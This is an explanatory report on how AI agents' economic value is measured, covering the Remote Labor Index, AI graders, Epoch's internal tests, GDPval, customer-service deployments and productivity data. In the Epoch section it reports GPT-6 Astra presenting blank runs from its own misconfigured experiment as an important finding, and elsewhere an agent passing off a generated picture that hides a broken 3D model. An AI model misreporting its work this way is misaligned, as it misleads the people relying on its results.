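In October 2025, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published a test of this kind, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 358 freelancers on the website Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each sample of their past work. After discarding incomplete and unsuitable projects, they had 240 in 23 fields, including architecture, product design, video animation and data analysis. Most came from Upwork, and most of the rest came from people whose work the researchers had found online. The projects had taken professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth $143,991 in all. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

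The researchers excluded physical work, jobs that involve talking to the client, and jobs whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded the programming behind a website, which is among the work agents do best, because raters had to be able to inspect everything in a web browser. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the remaining projects lean towards images, video and 3D models, which AI models generally handle worse than text. A score of 16% on the index therefore does not mean that agents can do 16% of all remote work.

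### From a brief to a verdict

One client had an engagement ring with a rectangular, emerald-cut stone and wanted to see the ring with a marquise-cut stone, which is narrow and pointed at both ends. The freelancer delivered a new 3D model of the ring and realistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

An agent attempting this project gets the client's brief, a photograph of the old ring with a table of its specifications, and a list of the file types that raters can open. It has to build the ring in a modelling program, fit the new stone and produce the pictures. Raters then compare its files with the freelancer's and choose one of three verdicts:

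1. The agent's work is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It is acceptable and better than the freelancer's work.

The "automation rate" is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. In the original study, three people rated each project and the majority decided. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

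Claude Fable 5 attempted the ring in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that its ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded and looked unprofessional. A client would not have accepted it as finished work, so it was scored as a failure, the same as an empty file.

Mazeika and colleagues report that raters agreed more than 94% of the time. But nearly all the early deliverables were bad, and two raters who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time. So the figure is weak evidence of how well raters agree on close calls, which become more common as agents improve.

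Nobody has reported how a second freelancer would score against the first. If the two were equally good, the second would match or beat the first at least half the time, but not every time. The freelancers also probably sold the researchers work they were proud of, which would raise the standard. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human code patches that projects had already merged, so people probably wouldn't score 100% here either.

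### From 2.5% to 16%

The numbers of accepted projects in this table follow from the published percentages.

| Date | Agent | Projects accepted | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus (the best at launch) | 6 of 240 | 2.5% |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 of 240 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 15 of 240 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 of 240 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 of 240 | 15.8% |

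Early reports, including Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, gave Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that raters could score only 218 projects before the American government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 had succeeded at 35 of them. If it had failed the remaining 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Chinese news report 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) adds that the 22 came evenly from all fields and levels of difficulty, so leaving them out should not have inflated the score. The later figure of 15.8% suggests that raters eventually scored the rest and accepted three.

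Chance is a bigger source of uncertainty than the missing projects. Fable 5's 38 successes are consistent with a true success rate of about 12% to 21%, and Manus's six with a rate of 1% to 5%. Those ranges are far enough apart to show a real improvement, but the five-project difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be luck.

Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, ranked Fable 5 first in July. The July version predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best rate is probably higher now. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* gives the benchmark the same "Not enough info" label as FrontierCode.

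### The model and its helpers

The researchers had also made it easier for agents to do well. At launch, agents had an hour for each project, a $30 budget and little useful software. By July, they had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when a job needed one, and more than 30 professional programs for work such as 3D modelling and video editing. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

They had also added a critic, a second agent that opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it accepts it or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety says that agents tend to overrate their own work and that the critic improved the results.

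The second agent probably helped most with basic faults, since it can notice that a video stops halfway much more easily than it can make an amateurish drawing look professional. When Scale Labs classified the early failures, 45.6% involved poor quality, such as childish drawings. But 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too soon, and 17.6% involved technical problems, such as empty or corrupt files. A project could fail in more than one way.

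The researchers did not rerun an older model with the new arrangements, so nobody can say how much of the rise from 4.2% to 8.3% came from better models. However, they told Brand and Burnham that agents already had some of the new help, in the form of more time and software, when Claude Opus 4.5 was tested and scored only 3.75%. Those changes were evidently not enough by themselves to produce the rise.

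The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner, because both worked in Anthropic's Claude Code with a critic. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but it costs more per token, and the researchers set the limits so that most projects would finish within them. Most of the rise from 8.3% to 15.8% is therefore probably due to the change of model, not the larger budget.

### Why AI graders were too generous

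Paying people to examine every deliverable is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate the rating with a judge built from a leading AI model. The judge opened both sets of files in the proper programs and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The center adjusted the judge's threshold until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, as human raters had. It then tested the judge on work from two models the judge had not evaluated before.

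| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 15. Even if those 43 included all 15, the judge passed about 28 that a client would have rejected. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a developer could use it to tell which of two versions is better, but not whether either is good enough to sell.

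The researchers say this is because judging the work takes the same skills as doing it. In one project, an agent had to turn a scanned plan, photographs and measurements into a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the bathroom was misshapen and had no surface textures. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the model in a 3D program and look around, and agents are still poor at operating such programs.

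The critic may have made this worse. The newer agents revised their work until this AI reviewer approved it, which removed many of the faults an AI judge can detect. The remaining faults were more likely to be ones only people notice. The researchers do not discuss this possibility, but they could test it by having the judge score the same models' work without the critic.

Calibrating an AI grader on work from old models is also a weak guide to how well it will grade newer ones. When nearly all the work is crude, a grader can be right almost every time by rejecting crude work, so the researchers could not tell from those projects how it would treat work that looks finished but has a serious fault. A benchmark that uses an AI grader with a fixed threshold could therefore exaggerate progress as models improve, although checking specific points that an expert has written down, as in FrontierCode,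 is an easier task for a model.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

A freelance project comes with everything the worker needs, but employees also have to know what their organisation wants. Epoch AI tried to account for this by testing agents on its own staff's work. In an earlier attempt, described in *How close is AI to taking my job*, one of its researchers tried to give agents some of his own tasks. The agents failed all of them, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

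Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the larger test, from October 2026, which had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of experiments. Each of six models got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would have, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

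Epoch graded AI models' work by the standards it applies to employees. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have handed a task over to a model only if the work met every requirement, and it would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

The models did best at tasks with clear instructions, such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to infer a standard from examples or decide what was worth doing. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's charts, but the model still produced one cluttered with far too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple chart.

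GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when it ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these blanks as an important finding about what the models could do. To discover the error, someone had to ask why so many answers were missing, because reading the conclusion would not have been enough.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, Hong (2026) again reported on six models, including the two that then led Epoch's general index of AI ability. None met the standard for an employee.

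Epoch's tests are small, and they give a model only one attempt at each task, so they cannot show how consistent it is. They probably also understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do, because Epoch drops tasks that have become too easy. It removed one chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it has since automated part of that work. If Epoch keeps replacing easy tasks, scores could stay near 65% for years while agents take over more of the institute's work.

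### What a partly finished job is worth

A job that meets 65% of the requirements may be less than 65% done. Hong and colleagues suspect that models meet the easier requirements first, for example by suggesting promising research questions but failing to turn them into workable experiments.

Suppose a task would take an employee ten hours by hand. Let v be the share of that time that the agent's usable work replaces, and c the time needed to check everything, also as a share of the ten hours. Then:

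time saved = v − c

If the finished part would have taken six hours and checking takes one, the employee saves half the time. If the agent has done only the easy part, which would have taken two hours, and checking takes two, the employee saves nothing. An obvious fault, such as a crowded chart, keeps c small. GPT-6 Astra's missing answers would have made c much larger, because the employee would have had to examine the experiment itself.

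The value of the work also depends on who receives it. A jeweller with modelling software might fix the prongs on Fable 5's ring in a few minutes, while a customer without it could not use the file. The ring adds nothing to the automation rate in either case, so the rate underestimates how useful agents are to professionals.

It can also make them look cheaper for clients than they are. If an agent's attempt costs a, checking it costs c in money, and a professional charges H, then a client who tries the agent first and hires the professional only after a failure saves money on average when:

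a + c < p × H

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds. At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, a client with a $200 project should spend no more than about $32 on trying the agent and checking its work. For a $600 project, roughly the average in the index, the limit is about $95. The researchers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project but have not published what it spent.

Mazeika and colleagues' own measure of savings, "autoflation", counts the agent's cost for each project it completes and the professional's price for the rest. It leaves out the money spent on failed attempts. With a $50 agent, a $200 project and the same success rate, this method gives an average cost of about $176, a saving of 12%. But a client who tried the agent first would pay for it every time and spend about $218 on average, more than the professional charges.

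The lower figure would be right if clients knew in advance which projects the agent could do. They can guess to some extent. Scale Labs found that early agents succeeded mostly at making sound effects, separating voices from music, designing logos and advertisements, writing reports and collecting data. A client who used agents only for these jobs would have a much higher p than average.

### Why GDPval scores are higher

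AI does much better on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of paid work, released in 2025. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. Experts wrote the tasks, and other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which they prefer, or call it a tie. In February 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of the comparisons and tied 14%, usually reported together as 74%. The best score on the Remote Labor Index at the time was about 4%.

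Brand and Burnham compared the two with APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the recruitment company Mercor.

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Real freelance projects | Written by experts and made hard for models | Written by experts |
| Typical output | Video, images, 3D models | A written answer | Documents, spreadsheets, slides |
| Materials supplied | Only what the job needs | Many irrelevant files as well | Only what the job needs |
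| Average time for a professional | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Who judges | People | An AI model with a checklist | People |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

One GDPval task is to write a price quotation from a medical equipment supplier. The worker gets a spreadsheet of prices and has to look up some international standards on the web. Language models are good at finding and arranging information like this, and the task doesn't require them to operate a 3D program.

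The kind of work seems to affect agents' success more than how long the work takes a person. Brand and Burnham think that agents score lower on the index partly because its projects take people longer. But in the Center for AI Safety's July results, agents' success did not fall as the professional's time rose, and if anything rose slightly. A task that takes a person hours, such as digital art, may take an agent minutes, while agents still fail at some quick tasks, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game. APEX-Agents also has much shorter tasks than GDPval and lower scores.

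Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* gives another reason: GDPval's detailed instructions suit AI better than the loose briefs of real clients. This is probably true of design, where a client may not be able to describe a good logo but can recognize one. But Mazeika and colleagues also checked their briefs for completeness and went back to freelancers for anything missing. Neither benchmark requires an agent to ask the client questions, although asking them is a large part of many jobs.

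GDPval may also be somewhat too easy. According to Brand and Burnham, about 5% of its tasks require work written as of a date that has now passed. One is an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a model can now write using information about what happened. They also note that little is known about whether the judges thought like customers or reacted to how polished the work looked.

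Winning a comparison doesn't show that a client would accept the work. Experts might prefer the AI's contract even if neither were safe to sign, or prefer the person's when the AI's would have been good enough. The AI's faults in the 26% of comparisons it lost could range from a dull layout to an invented price. An employer would need to know how serious those faults were before letting the AI send quotations by itself.

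### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI also measures how often the agents its own researchers use succeed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October agents completed, without further help, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

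These figures come from deployment, where researchers choose tasks they want done, so they are more realistic than a benchmark but harder to compare over time. Even if the agents stay the same, the average will rise if researchers learn to hand over more suitable tasks, and fall if they trust the agents with harder ones. OpenAI also sells the agents, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

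A 46% success rate is useful here, as long as checking an attempt takes much less time than doing the task. Unlike most clients on Upwork, the researchers are experts who can spot many failures and do the work themselves. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $550,000 over a year of 230 working days, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

### How long the gap might last

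Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the methods that got agents to 90% on a task will get them to 100%. Some scores have doubled in seven months or risen sixfold in eight, so it seems rash to claim that any gap is permanent. But a rise from 2.5% to 15.8% doesn't show that agents can get from 90% to 99%, and the index can't yet be used to test that.

One way to compare the two is to count successes per failure. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent went from one success per 39 failures to about one per five in eight months, roughly a sevenfold gain. If that pace continued, agents would reach 50% success early in 2027, 90% late that year and 99% in the second half of 2028. Each further nine would take about the same time, as in Karpathy's march of nines.

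Some of the gain came from critics, software and larger budgets, which researchers can add only once. If these account for half of the gain on this scale, agents would reach 50% in the summer of 2027, 90% early in 2029 and 99% in the autumn of 2030. These dates are extrapolated from two points and are not a forecast. Even the slower dates fall well within a decade. Going from 50% to 99% would take about a year and a half on the faster dates and about three years on the slower ones. During that time, agents could do many freelance jobs, but nobody could safely sell the results unchecked.

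Each agent attempts each project only once, so nobody knows whether Fable 5 would finish the same 38 projects every time. To find out, the researchers could run Fable 5 five times on all 240 projects. That would cost up to $180,000 in model use at the July limit, and people would have to inspect 1,200 deliverables because the AI judge would accept too many bad ones.

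## Companies: customer service, stalled pilots and returns

A company that uses AI in its own business can judge the results without paying a panel of raters, by tracking how many customers write in again, how many hours its staff work and, eventually, how much money it makes. Customer service was among the first jobs companies gave to generative AI, partly because they already kept such records for it.

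### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer chats in its first month. This was two-thirds of the total, and Klarna said it equalled the work of 700 full-time agents. The company also said customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, solved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Klarna expected the assistant to improve profit by $40 million, Fortune (2024) reported.

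The figure of 700 is plausible. If 700 people shared 2.3 million chats, each would handle about 3,300 a month, or one for every three minutes of a full-time job. Since a chat with a person took 11 minutes, each agent would need to handle about four at once, and text agents often handle several. But the figure measures only volume. Klarna did not say it had assigned chats at random, and an assistant that takes the simple questions and passes the rest to people will look quick and popular even if it would answer the hard ones badly.

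In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that service had suffered as a result. Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers remotely, and he said that customers should always be able to reach a person if they wanted one. Klarna kept its AI assistant, though many reports treated the change as the end of the experiment. That November it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

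Klarna's accounts are not enough to confirm that saving. Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 revenue rose 12%, the net loss shrank and the adjusted operating result turned positive. It attributes these results to a higher volume of payments and slower growth in transaction costs, neither of which has much to do with answering customers. Klarna could test the assistant more directly by sending a random share of chats straight to human agents and comparing how many customers in each group had to write in again.

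### Helping agents instead of replacing them

Better evidence comes from a software company that kept its agents and gave them an assistant. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents, mostly from the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for small American businesses. The assistant ran on one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, and its developers had trained it to favour replies like those of the best agents. It suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore.

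The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting:

effect = (change in output of agents with the tool) − (change in output of agents without it over the same period)

This removes the effects of anything that affected everyone, such as a month of unusually easy questions, and of any lasting difference in skill between agents. The result would still be misleading if managers had given the tool first to teams that were about to improve anyway, but the researchers found no sign that those teams were already improving faster than the others.

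Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents resolved about 30% more and also gave better answers. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their answers fell slightly, probably because they had little to learn from the assistant and its suggestions took time to read. New agents improved faster with the tool and kept some of the gain when the software was down, so they seem to have learned from the suggestions.

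A company whose agents resolve 15% more problems an hour could handle the same work with about 87 agents instead of 100 (1/1.15). That is a useful saving, but far smaller than the one Klarna announced. Because a human agent reads every suggestion before the customer does, an occasional bad one also does less harm than it would in a system like those in τ-bench, where nobody checks.

The 15% may not apply to other kinds of customer service. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, notes that the software company's agents had long, complex conversations and that the researchers mainly measured problems solved per hour. Alibaba's results also suggest that AI can disrupt the best agents' work.

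### What a wrong answer costs

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and in February 2024 ordered the airline to pay him C$812, including interest and fees. The conversation took place before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot was probably an older kind that picked from prepared answers. But a company that uses a language model would have the same difficulty denying responsibility for what it told a customer.

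Klarna's saving of $40 million a year, spread over 2.3 million chats a month, comes to about $1.45 a chat. One mistake costing C$812, or about US$600, would therefore cancel the saving on roughly 400 chats. Most wrong answers cost the company much less, because few customers go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars.

The customer usually bears the loss when a chatbot gives a wrong answer. New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to explain its rules to business owners. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site, tested it and found that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both practices are illegal. Ten of the site's staff separately asked about the vouchers, and all got the same wrong answer. If an employer had followed the advice, the workers would have lost the money, but the city's budget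 would have recorded only the low cost of answering questions. The city added warnings and kept the chatbot running. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down.

An organisation that judges a chatbot only by its own costs will therefore tend to think it is doing better than it is.

### The 95% figure

In August, Fortune (2025) reported that nearly all companies' generative AI pilots were stuck, citing a report from NANDA, an MIT project that develops ways for AI agents to work together. Dozens of outlets repeated that 95% of pilots fail, and technology shares fell that week. Three days later, Fortune (2025) explained that investors had misread the report as an indictment of AI as a whole.

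For *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. Fortune had given larger numbers for the study, 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. The researchers asked how far organisations had got with general chatbots such as ChatGPT and with tools built for a particular task.

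| | General chatbots | Custom tools |
|---|---|---|
| Looked into them | 80% of organisations | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Succeeded | 40% | 5% |
| Successes as a share of pilots | 80% | 25% |

The 95% figure counts every organisation outside the 5%. As the podcaster Wiblin (2026) pointed out, this includes the 80% that never ran a pilot of a custom tool and so could not have failed at one. The mistake comes from the report itself, not from journalists. The report refers to a "95% failure rate", and its summary says 95% of organisations get "zero return", although its own chart shows 40% of organisations succeeding with general chatbots.

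Challapally and colleagues also define success in two ways. Beside the chart, they count a custom tool as successful if users or executives have reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, they define success as use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets. A tool that saved each employee five minutes a day might meet the appendix's definition but not the chart's.

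This probably explains an inconsistency elsewhere in the report, which gives deployment rates of about 67% for tools that organisations developed with an outside partner and 33% for those they built themselves. Any mixture of the two would have a rate of at least 33%, but the chart implies 25%. Other numbers are harder to reconcile, such as the share of spending that goes to sales and marketing, which is 50% on one page and 70% on another.

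If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, it represents two or three organisations. If it was three, the true rate could be from about 1% to 16%. About ten of the 52 would have run pilots, and three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between 7% and 65%. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) criticised the report for disclosing little about whom the researchers had interviewed or how they had collected the data.

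Wiblin noted that all four contributors were developing or selling AI agents. The report concludes that companies' tools fail because they do not remember or learn, and it recommends agents, including NANDA's own framework, as the remedy. But Wiblin overstates the tools' success when he concludes that a quarter of custom tools quickly made a profit. A tool counted as a success if someone mentioned a marked gain in productivity or profit, and nobody audited these claims.

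Companies run pilots to find out what works, so a high failure rate, even if accurate, would not mean they had wasted their money. If each pilot costs the same and a quarter of them succeed, the pilots pay for themselves when a success is worth more than four times the cost of a pilot. If only 5% succeed, a success has to be worth more than twenty times the cost of a pilot.

The interviews are more useful than the percentages. One lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on contract analysis software, but she preferred to draft in ChatGPT because she could keep correcting it until she got what she wanted. She would not use ChatGPT for sensitive contracts, because it did not retain her clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes. Others complained that custom tools failed on unusual cases. Employees at more than 90% of the companies regularly used their own chatbot accounts for work, while only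 40% of the companies had bought a subscription. People who used a tool without being told to, and sometimes without permission, evidently needed it, and their complaints were mostly about dependability.

### Who runs the surveys

Two months later, a survey by the Wharton business school appeared to contradict NANDA. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can’t Trust Most AI Studies*, compares the headlines that 95% of pilots fail and that 75% of large companies already see a positive return. Both could be roughly true, because Wharton asked managers about generative AI of any kind, including cheap subscriptions that may pay for themselves if an employee saves one hour a month. NANDA's 5% included only custom tools with a marked effect.

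Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 business leaders in 24 countries. A quarter said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI pilots into production, and 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months. The survey ran in August and September 2025, so that period ended by the spring of 2026, and a follow-up could check how many organisations met their forecast.

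If a pilot goes into production, that means only that someone decided to keep it. The project may still lose money, and Deloitte's survey respondents were much more likely to report gains in efficiency than in revenue. Managers may also overrate projects they approved.

All three surveys came from organisations with something to sell. NANDA's researchers develop agents. Deloitte earns fees by helping companies move pilots into production, so it benefits if clients believe they are behind but could soon catch up. Wharton ran its survey with GBK Collective, a consulting firm. The answers may still be accurate, but a government survey or company accounts would better support a claim about the whole economy.

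### What company accounts show

Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees no financial payoff from AI outside the technology sector. *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises his evidence, which comes mainly from company accounts. Profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker are rising at the seven largest technology companies and flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 share index. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the seven companies' margins rose from about 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while the others' stayed near 10%.

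Slok's figures rule out a large gain in profits at the typical big company, but a small gain could easily fail to show up in them. For example, a company with revenue of $100 million and costs of $90 million might spend 3% of those costs on customer service. If its agents all became 15% more productive and the company cut their hours to match, it would save about $350,000. Its margin would rise from 10% to 10.35%, before it paid for the software.

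Other things move margins by much more than that. *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026) reports that health care companies' margins have halved since 2015, a fall that began long before ChatGPT. Competition can also hide a gain. If every insurer saves money with AI and cuts prices to keep its customers, margins stay the same and policyholders benefit.

Surveys that ask companies directly avoid some of these problems. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

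The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) reports that 95.7% of firms said that winter that AI had not changed how many people they employed, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. The share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% on 1 November 2026, according to Census figures tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was about 41% by early October.

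Changes in the Bureau's wording make longer comparisons risky. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. In September 2025, Apollo published a chart that seemed to show large firms giving up on AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, updated the chart and found steady growth under the broader question, which covers any business function. In October 2026, an executive order led the Bureau to rename AI "Super Intelligence" in the survey. The reported share dipped from 24.6% to 24.2% and then recovered.

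According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, 57% of firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to assist people with their tasks. Firms that used it more widely performed better commercially, perhaps because AI helped them or because successful firms have more money to try new things.

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had better data on workers, combining surveys of about 25,000 Danish employees in 11 occupations, including customer support and software development, with official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time, but by 2024 neither earnings nor hours had changed by more than about 1%. These workers used early chatbots for part of the day, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a tool that a company had built into one job.

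*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) also found gains in randomized experiments, which tested seven uses of generative AI on millions of shoppers at one online retailer. Sales rose by 0 to 16.3%, depending on how much the AI added to what the retailer was already doing. Prices and other inputs stayed the same, so the extra sales were a rise in productivity. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Goldman Sachs had found no effect on productivity across the economy but gains of about 30% in customer support and software development.

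### A billion users and $100 billion

The strongest evidence on the other side is how many people use AI and how much they pay. More than a billion people use it. The writer Benjamin Todd estimated in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July. This is their rate of sales extended over a year, so they had not yet earned that much. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

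Revenue on this scale makes it very hard to argue that nobody needs the technology, but it doesn't show that customers are getting their money's worth. To show that, they would have to keep paying after measuring the results. Suppose companies start 100 trials a month and abandon each one after six months. The number of running trials climbs to 600 and stays there, and the supplier's revenue looks healthy as long as new companies keep arriving. Abandoned trials alone can't easily produce several years of rapid growth, unless each new group of buyers spends more than the last. A supplier could settle the question by publishing how much its customers from two years ago spend today.

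Some buyers are also spending investors' money. Slok wrote that venture-backed start-ups were buying more and more AI, while ordinary large companies had begun to treat it as a cost to control. If investors pay a start-up's AI bill, the supplier's revenue reflects the investors' hopes as well as demand from the start-up's customers.

Prices may be too low to last. Companies that make AI models and applications have an operating margin of −59%, according to Slok's figures in an August report from Fortune (2026). They spend $159 for every $100 of revenue, so at their present costs they would have to charge 59% more and keep every customer to break even. But part of the spending goes on developing future models, so a company could be making money on each answer while losing it overall. Outsiders would need separate figures for the cost of running the models and the cost of research to tell whether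 today's customers pay for what they use.

People who pay for a chatbot themselves tell us more about whether it is useful than companies with an experimental budget do. Someone who spends $20 of her own money each month for two years has had plenty of time to notice whether it helps her, and NANDA found many such people in its interviews. Their employers may still see no return. An employee who finishes a report an hour early may do other work, improve the report or go home, and none of these necessarily changes the company's profit.

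### Why factories waited for electricity

Optimists often reply that useful technologies can take decades to affect productivity. In the 1980s, the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but computers did raise American productivity growth in the late 1990s. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Slok had recalled Solow's remark and said that AI might not follow the same course.

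The best-known version of the argument comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920. Manufacturing productivity rose much faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and David linked roughly half of the acceleration to electric motors.

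The delay came from the way factories were built. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. Owners arranged the machines around the shaft, often on several floors, and the shaft had to keep turning even if only one machine was in use. The first factories to buy an electric motor mostly put it where the steam engine had been. They saved some fuel but kept the same shaft, belts and layout.

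The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed shafts, so they could be cheaper, single-story buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Owners had little reason to pull down a factory that still ran well, so many waited until it wore out.

A company that adds a chatbot to an unchanged process may be like a factory that replaced its steam engine with one big electric motor but kept its old layout. A customer service department might gain more by using the chatbot's records to find out why customers were writing in and then fixing the causes, but that would require other departments to change how they work. Changing an office is quicker than replacing a factory, so companies seem unlikely to need the forty years that factories took.

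David's example is biased, because historians study the delays that ended in success and rarely write about factories that waited for a technology that never paid off.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson also identified a measurement problem. A company that adopts a new technology usually has to retrain its staff, clean up its data and redesign the work. Accountants count most of this as an expense, although it is an investment that brings returns later. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

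Suppose a company has 100 employees.

| Period | Making products | Redesigning the work | Units made | Measured output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| During the redesign | 95 | 5 | 950 | 9.5 |
| After the redesign | 100 | 0 | 1,100 | 11 |

In the middle row the company looks 5% less productive, but five of its employees are developing a better way of working, which the accounts do not record. The accounts later overstate the improvement because they include the extra 100 units but not the work that made them possible. The three economists estimated that counting the hidden investment that accompanied earlier computer hardware and software would have made American productivity about 16% higher than the official level by the end of 2017.

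The same pattern appeared in American factories that adopted industrial AI before 2022. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that these factories lost productivity at first, but that the early adopters that survived grew faster than similar factories later on. Most of the systems were not generative, and the later gain excludes factories that did badly and closed.

### Telling delay from absence

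Productivity would be flat both early in a J-curve and if AI did nothing, so believers can explain away any disappointing figure by asking for more time. The two explanations do imply different results on other measures.

| What to check | If the gains are delayed | If there are few gains to come | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganisation | Companies retrain staff and redesign the work | They buy the software and leave the work alone | Two-thirds of American firms that use AI only assist people with their tasks |
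| Early adopters | They pull ahead of similar companies | They perform about the same | Broad users do better, but may have been better companies already |
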